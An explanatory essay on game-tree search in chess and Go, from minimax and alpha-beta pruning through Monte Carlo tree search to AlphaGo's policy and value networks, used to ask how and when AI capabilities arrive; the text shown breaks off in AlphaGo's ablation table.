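# Why brute-force search failed in some domains, and what that implies about how AI capabilities arrive

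## Chess and the success of fast search

Brute-force search solves problems by examining very many possible continuations, with little judgement about which deserve attention. Its most famous success came in May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same method fell far short of the top players at Go, an East Asian board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. No program beat a top Go player until 2016, when AlphaGo did so by combining search with learned judgement. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) reports that Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did.

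The nineteen years between those results matter beyond the two games because people who forecast AI want to know which abilities will come late and which will come with little warning. Some of those abilities are dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems. One possible guide is task structure: the number of options at each step, the length of the task, the difficulty of judging success, the amount of hidden information, and the supply of simulators or data. Chess is a good first case because fast search worked there and programmers tracked their progress for half a century.

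### The game tree and minimax

The possible continuations of a chess game form a game tree, in which each point is a position and each branch is a legal move to a new position. One level of the tree, a single move by one player, is called a ply. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces the word to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. The average number of legal moves in a position is the branching factor, which is about 35 in chess.

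In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine could choose a move from such a tree using minimax, a rule that assumes each side always picks the move that is best for itself. The machine scores every finished game +1 if it wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if it loses, then works backwards. A position is worth the highest value among the positions that can follow it if the computer is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. With enough computing power this procedure would play perfect chess, but nobody has nearly enough. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that the complete tree has about 10^60 positions, roughly a thousand times the number of hydrogen atoms in the sun.

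Shannon got around this by stopping the search at a chosen depth and estimating the value of the positions reached. An evaluation function supplies the estimate by scoring a position without playing it out. In chess programs, this function has mostly counted material (a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three), with smaller amounts added for factors such as king safety and mobility.

A tree of two plies is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the computer has three moves, A, B and C, the opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluation function gives these scores, in pawns, from the computer's side:

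| Computer's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
| B | 0 | +9 | +4 | 0 |
| C | −3 | +5 | +1 | −3 |

Minimax values each move by its lowest entry in the table, because the opponent chooses the reply. Move B has the highest entry, +9 for winning the opponent's queen, but the opponent will choose the reply that leads to 0, so minimax picks A.

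### Skipping what cannot matter

A program that reads this table from the top left can choose a move using five of the nine scores. It needs all three replies to A, which give A a value of +1. The first reply to B scores 0. Since the opponent can choose that reply, B can be worth at most 0, so the program drops B without checking the other two replies. It drops C after one reply for the same reason. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move. Alpha and beta are the two running bounds the program uses to decide when to skip.

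How much the program can skip depends entirely on the order of its search. If it instead starts with C, then B, then A, and considers the replies to each move from best to worst for the computer, it has to examine all nine replies.

For a uniform tree with b moves at every position and a depth of d plies, plain minimax must score b^d positions at the bottom. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved that alpha-beta with perfect ordering must score only b^(d/2) + b^(d/2) − 1, where for odd d one exponent rounds up and the other down. With b = 3 and d = 2, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, as in the table. In a large tree, the total is close to the square root of minimax's total (about twice the square root when d is even), so alpha-beta can search nearly twice as deep with the same effort.

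Perfect ordering would require already knowing the best moves, which the search is meant to find. Programs get surprisingly close with tricks that take little computation. They give priority to captures, because the refutation of a bad move is often a capture, and to moves that refuted a neighbouring line. They also search to one ply, then two, then three, using the best moves from each pass to order the next. Marsland reports that the first people to try this repeated search were surprised that it often took less time than searching straight to the full depth.

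Stopping at a fixed depth can also produce a wrong evaluation when captures are still under way. If the search ends just after a queen has taken a pawn, the evaluation function counts the extra pawn but misses the recapture on the next ply. The usual remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the normal limit with captures, and sometimes checks, until the position is calm enough to score. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. The extra captures multiply the number of positions by two to four, whereas four more plies can multiply it by a thousand. Programs typically spend at least half their computing time on quiescence search.

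Quiescence search reduces a more fundamental problem, the horizon effect, but doesn't remove it. When a loss is unavoidable, a program can play delaying moves that push the loss past its maximum search depth, where it no longer counts. In one of Marsland's examples, Black is about to lose the queen to a bishop and can block the bishop's path with four pawns, one after another. After eight plies the queen is still on the board, so the search counts only the four pawns as lost, although Black will go on to lose the queen too.

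Hans Berliner, who described the horizon effect, argued in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) that nobody could extend the structure of the day's programs to master-level play. Ten years later Belle, a special-purpose chess machine from Bell Laboratories, earned a US master rating even though its search also had a horizon. Berliner was right that every program of the period had this defect, but he missed that a program could keep the defect and still lose fewer games to it as its search got deeper. In August 1997 Berliner told *Science News*, "Brute force is a practical way of doing things."

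### How far 36 billion positions reach

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At the regulation pace of three minutes a move, that comes to about 36 billion positions per move.

Without pruning, this allows a search to depth d, where 35^d = 3.6 × 10^10. That gives about 6.8 plies, or between three and four moves by each side. With ideal pruning, 35^(d/2) = 3.6 × 10^10, so d doubles to about 13.7. Knuth and Moore's formula has two terms of that size, and keeping both lowers d to about 13.3. The actual machine reached about 12 plies in ordinary lines. Without any pruning, a 12-ply search would have taken it more than 500 years per move.

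Deep Blue searched a ply or so less deeply than it could have in theory with ideal pruning. Ideal pruning to 12 plies requires only about 3.7 billion positions, a tenth of the number the machine could search. Quiescence search accounts for a good part of the remaining positions, as do the extensions that, as Hsu describes, followed forcing lines to a depth of about 40 plies.

The arithmetic also simplifies real chess, overstating the work of search in some ways and understating it in others. Real chess trees are uneven, since a player in check may have two or three legal moves and a player in a quiet middlegame may have forty. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, which a program can store and need not search again. Programs also never order moves perfectly. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues measured these effects in tournament programs for chess, checkers and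 Othello in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994). At positions the programs had searched deeply, the first move they tried was good enough to end the search there more than 90% of the time. In results collected from four chess programs, the search trees were 1.2 to 2.2 times the theoretical minimum size. Recognising repeated positions shrank the minimal tree of a 9-ply chess search by a factor of four.

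Plaat and colleagues concluded that the uniform tree is not suitable for predicting how real programs perform. That is surely right for precise predictions, but the uniform tree describes Deep Blue fairly well as a rough account. Hsu described the number of positions as growing about a thousandfold with every four plies, or about 5.6 times per ply. That is close to 5.9, the square root of 35, which is the growth per ply in a uniform tree with 35 moves per position and ideal alpha-beta pruning.

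### Why counting pieces was enough

None of this explains why looking 12 plies ahead should produce good chess, because the program still has to score the positions at the end of the search. Hsu estimated in IEEE Spectrum that Deep Blue's evaluation function probably graded a single position no better than a middling amateur would. But it graded 200 million positions a second, while a strong human player considers about two, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001).

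Fast search succeeded in chess partly because material is easy to count and is a fairly good guide to who is winning. Material also tends to change hands soon. A master sees that a knight stands badly and knows from experience that this will do harm. But a program that searches deeply enough reaches the positions in which the knight, or a pawn the knight should have defended, is gone. It can then replace a subtle judgement about the present position with an obvious one about a later position. Full-width search also fills the tree with terrible moves, which are easy to score. Hsu reports that in a typical 12-ply brute-force search, 60% to 90% of the positions are more than a pawn out of balance.

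Few people expected this. Shannon had distinguished programs that search every move (type A) from selective programs that search only promising ones (type B), and for decades most researchers bet on selection because it was closer to how humans play. Competition between programs settled the question in favor of type A. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied for first place with Chaos, one of the last selective programs, and then won the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge, and added that artificial intelligence researchers still did not readily accept the idea.

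Researchers could also measure how much an extra ply of search improved a program's play. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score when they meet. A player rated 200 points higher is expected to score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Beginners are rated around 800, the average player around 1500, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. In 1982 Ken Thompson had Belle play against copies of itself that searched one ply less, at depths from three to eight plies, and the deeper copy rated an average of 246 points higher. Other teams repeated the experiment with their own programs and got figures around 200. The gain did not seem to shrink with depth.

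The gain from each extra ply does shrink, but detecting this took far more games than anyone had played. Thompson's matches had 20 games each. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed the earlier experiments, found that none could support a confident estimate, and estimated that a match needed at least 1,000 games. He then ran matches of that size with Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. Over the full experiment of 24,000 games, the gain from one more ply fell from 169 points at 6 plies to 84 at 12. The deeper program won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. Haworth later recalculated the statistics and found the result better supported than Heinz had claimed. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the rate of decline depends on the quality of the evaluation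 function, among other things.

A gain of 84 points is still substantial. Fritz prunes some lines and extends others in its own way, so its plies are not equivalent to Deep Blue's, but the experiment gives no sign that deeper search had stopped improving play at the depths Deep Blue reached.

### The machine and the match

The 1997 Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work for each position. In a 12-ply search, software on the processors handled the first eight plies, where it could be selective about which lines to extend. The chips handled the last four plies and the quiescence search, which together contained more than 99% of the positions.

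An earlier version of Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then pinpointed the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu wrote. For the rematch, the team redesigned the chip to hold as much chess knowledge as it could and made speed a secondary goal. It also made the weights in the evaluation function adjustable in software and changed them between games. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½ to 2½ when Kasparov resigned the last game on 11 May 1997.

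"Brute force" is a slightly unfair name for Deep Blue's method of beating Kasparov. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) listed a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the reasons for the win, along with the chips and parallel hardware. But programmers and grandmasters had put the chess knowledge in by hand, and it would have been of little use to a machine that looked only four plies ahead.

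### Half a century of ratings

Ratings show that chess programs overtook humans much more gradually than the match made it seem. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, in 1957, at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. It dates superhuman play to 2006, about 49 years later, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest-rated human, Kasparov, was rated 2851.

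Both ends of that span are debatable. AI Impacts could not find a transparent source for the early ratings. The end date depends on what "superhuman" means, and *Historic trends in chess AI*, also by AI Impacts, uses 1997, which gives 40 years. The later date seems better, because winning a match does not show that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, and six games are very little evidence by the standard that Heinz applied to self-play. Either way, machines spent four or five decades between the level of a human beginner and that of the human champion.

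They also climbed through it without large jumps, at least in the years with good data. A jump is progress well above the earlier trend on a stated measure, and AI Impacts expresses its size as the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. From 1984 to 2018, the largest jump in the best rating on its list was a four-year jump in 2008, and part of that came from a change of test computers. The list did not include Deep Blue, which ran on custom chips.

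Faster hardware is a plausible explanation for the steady rise in ratings. In self-play experiments, the program Zugzwang gained an average of 109 points each time its speed doubled, over nine doublings. If strength rises by a roughly fixed amount per doubling, and computers keep doubling in speed, ratings will climb in a roughly straight line. Better software must have contributed too, since the Swedish testers did not change their machines every year.

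Progress may have been less steady before 1984. By Hsu's account in IEEE Spectrum, selective search kept every program at or below the level of an average tournament player, rated about 1400 to 1600, until the late 1970s. Chess 4.x, a full-width program, was about that strong by its programmers' estimate. Then they moved it to a supercomputer, and it won a tournament among players rated 1800 to 2000. This is one result from one program, and Hsu was arguing for brute force when he described it. If it is representative, the biggest jump in computer chess came when programmers changed methods and ran the new one on a fast machine, and the steady progress of the following decades came from pushing that method further.

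Experts did poorly at predicting when computers would surpass humans at chess. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said it would take ten years, and it took forty. At a panel discussion in 1984, when Belle was already playing at master level, Monty Newborn predicted five years, and Tony Scherzer and Bob Hyatt predicted about the end of the century. Marsland, who reports the exchange, said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known."

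Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, but its search method had wider use. Plaat and colleagues found that alpha-beta worked close to its theoretical best in Othello, with a branching factor of 10, and in checkers, with a branching factor of 3. Marsland expected brute force to become an essential part of intelligent systems generally. Most of the systems that did become important instead learn what Deep Blue's programmers wrote by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are good. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can use that ability to answer questions or write programs. An AI agent is a system, now usually a language model, that works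 towards a goal by taking actions, such as running a program, and choosing the next action based on the result.

For systems that learn, "general" can describe either the training method or the trained system. A general method works in many domains, even if every system it produces can do only one thing. A general system is a single system that is good at many things.

The history of chess suggests three questions to ask about any capability. Did it arrive late, compared with informed people's forecasts or with other skills? Did it arrive suddenly, with a jump on some stated measure? Did the gain spread to other skills, either because the method worked elsewhere or because the system itself could do more?

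## Go before 2016 and the failure of the same method

Go has few rules. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who occupies every empty point next to a connected group of enemy stones captures the group and takes it off the board. A player may pass, but may not immediately recreate the previous position. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

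Amateur Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale that runs to 9. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each rank between the two players. These handicaps are the best long-term record of how well Go programs played, because for decades no program could compete with a professional without one.

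People usually say that Deep Blue's method failed at Go because the game has too many possible moves. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, gave this explanation in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016), a collection of experts' reactions to AlphaGo. The explanation is correct but incomplete, and simple arithmetic shows how much of the failure it accounts for.

### How much the larger tree explains

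Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who worked on the Go program Fuego, put Go's branching factor at more than 250. Deep Blue searched 36 billion positions per move. With ideal alpha-beta pruning, a search of that size in Go would reach a depth d where 250^(d/2) = 3.6 × 10^10, or about 8.8 plies, compared with 13.7 in chess. Deep Blue would have needed about two weeks per move to look 12 plies ahead in Go, as it did in chess.

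Losing five plies is serious, but chess programs that looked eight or nine plies ahead were already good. Belle searched about eight plies when it reached master level. Grace reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that in Ken Thompson's experiments with Belle, a seven-ply search corresponded to roughly 2,000 Elo, about the level of the best chess programs of 1980. If the size of the tree were the only problem, a Go equivalent of Deep Blue should have played at least as well as a strong club player.

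The Go programs of the time were far below that. Until 2000, the program that won the Ing Cup then played trainee professionals in their early teens, ranked about 6 dan, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. In one year the record improved from a win with seventeen extra stones to a win with thirteen, but over another three years it did not improve. These programs ran on much weaker hardware than Deep Blue, so the comparison is imperfect.

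Smaller boards offer a better test. Beginners often learn on a 9-by-9 board, where the first player has only 81 moves to choose from and the number falls from there. Schaeffer and colleagues compared the number of possible positions in several games with the strength of the best programs in 2014:

| Game | Possible positions | Best programs in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | 10^28 | Superhuman |
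| 9-by-9 Go | 10^38 | Level with the best professionals |
| Chess | 10^45 | Superhuman |
| Chinese chess | 10^48 | Level with the best professionals |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 10^70 | Strong professional |
| 19-by-19 Go | 10^172 | Strong amateur |

Size clearly mattered, since the largest game had the weakest programs, but something else also made Go hard. Go on a 9-by-9 board has ten million times fewer positions than chess, yet no program beat a world-class player at it without a handicap until August 2009, when Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun. That was twelve years after Deep Blue's match, and Fuego used a different method.

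### Stones that are hard to count

Jay Burmeister and Janet Wiles compared Go with chess in *The Challenge of Go as a Domain for AI Research* (1995). They noted that a player has about 200 possible moves per turn in Go, against 35 in chess. They also noted that counting the pieces left on the board is a good guide to who will win at chess, but counting stones is a poor guide in Go.

A Go stone has value only if it survives. A group of stones is "alive" if the opponent can never capture it, which usually means that it surrounds two separate empty points that the opponent cannot fill at once. A large group that cannot make two such points is "dead", and its owner will lose both the stones and the territory around them. Dead stones may stay on the board until the game ends, and a program that counts them as assets will badly misjudge the position. The only way to tell whether a group is dead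 is to work through the moves that might kill or save it.

In chess, a program can often search a little deeper and count the lost material. Estimates of the length of a Go game range from 200 to 350 moves, and a weakness created early may not lead to a countable loss for a hundred moves. Searching eight or nine plies ahead therefore mostly leads to positions that are as hard to judge as the current one.

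Burmeister and Wiles also pointed to ladders, which beginners meet in their first games. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a fleeing group with one adjacent empty point. The defender extends to get a second, the attacker takes one away, and the chase zigzags across the board. The group dies if the chase reaches the edge, but escapes if it runs into a friendly stone on the way. The chase can last for dozens of plies, but a beginner can follow it by eye because each side has only one sensible move at a time. A program that searches every move to a depth of nine plies stops while the group is still on the board and misses the coming capture. This is the horizon effect again, but in Go it ruins play at beginner level.

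Programmers could write a special routine to read ladders, just as Deep Blue searched forcing lines well past its normal depth, but they had no comparable method for judging a whole board.

The difficulty of evaluating Go positions also makes the search tree larger. Alpha-beta pruning saves the most work when the program tries good moves first, which chess programs can do with little computation by starting with captures. Go has no comparably quick way to guess good moves, and with poor ordering, a search with Deep Blue's computing budget falls from the ideal 8.8 plies towards the 4.4 it would reach without pruning.

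Accurate evaluation would also use up the search budget. In IEEE Spectrum, Hsu estimated that determining whether one group of stones will survive takes a search of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions. If evaluating each position at the bottom of the tree required searching 1,000 positions, the ideal depth would fall from 8.8 plies to 6.3. If it required searching 1,000,000, the depth would fall to 3.8. Even these depths are optimistic, because a typical game can have more than ten such groups on the board at once, and the fate of one can depend on its neighbours.

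So a Go program that looked several moves ahead judged the resulting positions badly, and improving that judgment meant giving up almost all of the lookahead. The tradeoff was never this severe in chess.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The first method to get around this did without an evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a position is by playing many games from it to the end, largely at random, and counting how often each side wins. In its simplest form, the program needs to know only the rules. It repeats four steps:

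1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree downwards, choosing one move at each point, until reaching a position at the edge of the tree.
2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game is over. This random game is called a playout.
3. Score the finished game as a win or a loss, and add the result to the totals for every position on the path back to the top.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

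The choice of move in the first step does most of the work. A program that always follows the move with the best record so far may abandon a good move after a few unlucky playouts. One that spreads its playouts evenly wastes most of them on bad moves. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) that balances the two. At each point, the program picks the move with the highest value of

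w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, w is the number of those that the player to move won, N is the number of playouts that have gone through the position, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the move's win rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the program has rarely tried the move and shrinks as it tries the move more often. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

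Suppose the program has run 100 playouts from a position with three moves, and c is 1:

| Move | Playouts | Wins | Win rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The next playout goes to C, although C has the worst record, because ten playouts are little evidence of its strength. If C then loses four times in a row, its total drops to 0.86 and the program switches to B. With c at 0.25 instead of 1, the program would have chosen A over C.

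Over many thousands of playouts, this makes the tree grow very unevenly, with long branches below good moves and short ones below bad moves. The rule also selects the opponent's moves, based on the opponent's wins, so the search increasingly follows each side's best play. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that with enough playouts the search settles on the same move as minimax.

When time runs out, programs normally play the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest win rate. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of one move that has won 7 of 10 playouts and another that has won 65,000 of 100,000. The second has a lower win rate but is the safer choice.

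Random playouts helped because a finished game of Go is easy to score. Once the players have captured the dead stones and filled in the borders, a program only has to count. The rules therefore provide a checker, a procedure for reliably determining with little computation whether an attempt succeeded, but it works only at the end of the game. A playout continues the game to that point so the program can score it. Both sides play terribly, but equally so, and a player who starts with solid territory and safe groups will still win more of the playouts.

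This was only a partial answer, because random players get some positions systematically wrong. For example, a group may be safe as long as its owner answers a certain threat at one particular point. Any decent player would answer immediately, but in a random playout either side is about equally likely to play there first, so the group dies about half the time. Running more playouts only makes this wrong estimate more precise. The program corrects it only when the search tree grows far enough to include the threat and the reply, and with several such groups on the board, the tree has to cover all their combinations.

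Programmers improved the playouts by putting some Go knowledge back, biasing them towards obvious moves, such as saving stones from immediate capture, and towards replies that matched a stored library of 3-by-3 patterns. They also added a shortcut called rapid action value estimation, which gives credit to every point where the winner of a playout placed a stone, no matter when in the game it was placed. These statistics are crude, but each playout provides them for about half the board.

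### Rapid gains, then slower ones

Before 2006, processor speeds were doubling every two years, but the best Go programs used algorithms that hardly benefited, according to the *British Go Journal*'s article on AlphaGo. Monte Carlo tree search benefited more. In tests that Grace collected, each doubling of computation added something like 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program with half the computing power, though the gains shrank at higher levels. Chess programs gained by a similar amount, so after 2006 Go programmers had a method they could improve with faster hardware, as Deep Blue's designers had done in chess.

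The results came quickly. In 2008 the French program MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. Fuego's win on the small board followed a year later. Also in 2009, a version of the program Zen started playing on KGS, a popular online Go server, and it improved by close to one dan a year. By 2014 the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with only a four-stone handicap.

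Progress then slowed, as Schaeffer and colleagues noticed in 2014, and results from the following year were consistent with this. *Martin's Computer Go Adventures*, Müller's blog, describes a 2015 event at which three programs each played three professionals and an amateur. Zen received four stones against the professionals, the same handicap with which Crazy Stone had already won, and won only one of its four games. Aya did best, with three wins, but it received five stones against the professionals. These few games prove little, but they don't suggest that programs were closing the remaining four-stone gap at the old rate.

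*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) describes a similar pause in the strength of Go programs on KGS, followed by rapid improvement in the months around the end of 2015. A program from one or two researchers at Facebook rose by two or three dan within a few months to a solid 5 dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan. Both used neural networks to suggest moves. The pause therefore looks like the limit of random playouts with a little knowledge added, and it ended when programmers found a better way to judge moves.

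### When people expected Go to fall

Deep Blue's victory did not make experts optimistic about Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at the game. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, thought brute-force search was worthless for the game. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014) that ten years earlier he had not expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime, but now found it plausible that one soon would.

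Hsu disagreed with nearly everyone. In 2007 he predicted that within ten years brute force of the kind used in Deep Blue could produce a Go machine at world-champion level. His plan had three parts:

- To shrink the tree, he proposed null-move pruning. The program asks what would happen if it passed and let the opponent move twice in a row. If its position still looks good after a shallow search, the program stops examining that line. Hsu estimated that repeated use of this trick, together with alpha-beta, reduces the effective branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of moves. For Go that is about 4, less than the 5.9 of chess with alpha-beta alone.
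- To make evaluation affordable, he proposed storing the result of each local fight and reusing it until something nearby changed. The method had failed in chess, where pieces range across the whole board, but Go fights are more local.
- To pay for the remaining work, he expected custom chips to make a machine a million times faster than Deep Blue.

The first part of the plan is convincing and suggests that the size of the tree was the more tractable problem. The second part is the plan's weakest. Hsu wrote that a program has to calculate "several moves ahead" to know whether a stone is alive. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* replied that this is as difficult as the original problem. It also expressed doubt that stored results would stay valid for long, since distant stones affect local fights in intricate ways, and named UCT as more promising.

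Numenware's argument was stronger. Null-move pruning depends on knowing whether a position "still looks good", so Hsu's solution to the first problem assumed a solution to the second. But his claim about brute force remains untested, because nobody built a machine on the scale he proposed and played it against top players. His predicted date was very good, since AlphaGo beat a top player nine years later, although it used a different method.

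Other forecasters extended trends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and wrote that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Hiroshi Yamashita, extrapolating in 2011, had predicted that this would happen in 2015, a year too early. The forecasts differed partly because the forecasters measured the remaining gap differently. Measured by Crazy Stone's four-stone handicap in 2014, the gap would have closed in about 2018 if programs gained one stone a year.

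In early 2015 Michael Bowling, known for his work on computer poker, predicted that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about ten. In January 2016, when Google's DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna told Conn that many experts had not expected computers to master Go within the next decade.

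Whether computers mastered Go early therefore depends on which forecast is used. Brundage, who reports Yamashita's and Bowling's forecasts, argued that the surprise was overdone and that claims of a universal ten-year forecast rested on cherry-picked opinions. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own examples, which he chose after the result was known. He also concedes that the slowdown after 2011 would probably have led Yamashita to choose a later date had he redone his calculation, so Yamashita's forecast was close partly by luck. These scattered forecasts support, at most, the conclusion that computers mastered Go a few years ahead of the simple trend and well before many people in the field expected.

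### Was Go just neglected?

Perhaps strong Go programs came later than strong chess programs because fewer people worked on them, with less money and worse computers. IBM spent years designing chips for chess. Grace found that most Go programs came from individuals, pairs or university groups. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* mentions a November 2014 event where the programs ran on two-core laptops. Eleven months later, AlphaGo played the European champion on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Brundage adds that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, and that experts at a game-AI gathering a year or so earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

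Go also started later. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and superhuman play to 2017. That is 49 years, the same time chess took to get from its first complete program in 1957 to Rybka in 2006. But Go programmers had computers eleven years newer at every stage, during a period when computers improved enormously.

Neglect does not explain the weakness of Go programs before 2006 very well, because those programs could not have made good use of a bigger computer. Hardware was not enough afterwards either, since MoGo ran on a supercomputer in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional.

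As a rough estimate, more processors might have closed a third of the gap between the Go programs of 2015 and Lee Sedol, the top professional whom AlphaGo beat in 2016. On the scale that Brundage used, the programs Crazy Stone and Zen were rated a little below 2,200 and Lee about 3,500. Brundage could find no Go program before AlphaGo that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although Facebook's used 64 graphics chips. Going from 36 processors to AlphaGo's 1,202 is about five doublings. At 100 Elo points each, they would add perhaps 500 points, and probably less, since the gains shrink with further doublings.

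A stronger version of the argument is that money could have paid for more researchers, who might have found Monte Carlo tree search, or something better, years earlier. If so, the date when a program first beat a top Go player reflects how many people were looking for a new method as well as how hard the game is. More money would still not have made the old method work, since a better-funded project that copied Deep Blue would have had to decide which stones were alive.

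## AlphaGo and learned judgement

AlphaGo's designers trained neural networks on millions of positions until they could predict good moves and likely winners well enough to guide a search. The designers never wrote a rule for telling live stones from dead ones. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the system in enough detail to show which part addressed each of Go's difficulties.

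### Training the networks

The first network learned by imitation. The team trained a 13-layer network on about 29 million positions from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on KGS to predict the move the human had played. This kind of network, called a policy network, takes in a position and returns a probability for every legal move. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result. Two of its inputs came from a hand-written routine that reads ladders, so AlphaGo did not have to learn to read them.

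A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day of training, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a tree search program of about amateur 2 dan strength that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

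The value network, which estimates who will win from a given position, was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result, so a network trained on the human games memorised the results of those games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games with the self-play policy network and trained on a single position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new positions. The human dataset had only 160,000 games, so this solution required a program that could play itself and rules that could score every finished game.

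AlphaGo's policy network dealt with the large number of legal moves by ranking them in about three milliseconds. Earlier Go programs had nothing like the chess programs' rule of trying captures first. The value network judged positions. One pass through it was nearly as accurate as having the self-play policy network play many games to the end and averaging the results, and it took 15,000 times less computation.

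### How the search uses them

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but changed how the program chooses moves inside the tree and how it scores the positions at the edge. At each point it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations through the move, N is the number through the position, and c is a constant that DeepMind set to 5. The second term is an uncertainty bonus like the one in UCT, except that it now also depends on P.

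Take the three moves from the earlier UCT example, with the same records, and suppose that the policy network gives them probabilities of 60%, 38% and 2%:

| Move | Simulations | Q | P | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | +0.20 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| B | 30 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| C | 10 | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

UCT selected C because C had been simulated only a few times. AlphaGo's rule selects A and, if the averages hold, will not return to C until the position has had more than two thousand simulations. In a real position with 250 legal moves, most moves have a probability close to zero, so the search runs almost no simulations on them.

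When a simulation reaches the edge of the search tree, AlphaGo scores the position by giving equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a playout. In the playout, a much cruder policy picks each move in two microseconds and matches human players' moves 24% of the time. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most.

The imitation network worked better inside the search than the self-play version, although the self-play version was stronger. A search needs alternatives to compare, and Silver and colleagues presume that the imitation network did better because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training favours the single best one.

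### What each part was worth

DeepMind rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, all on one machine with 48 processors and 8 graphics chips (GPUs). When the team removed the policy network, they replaced it in the tree search with a simpler policy based on small patterns of stones.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
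| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, with no search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

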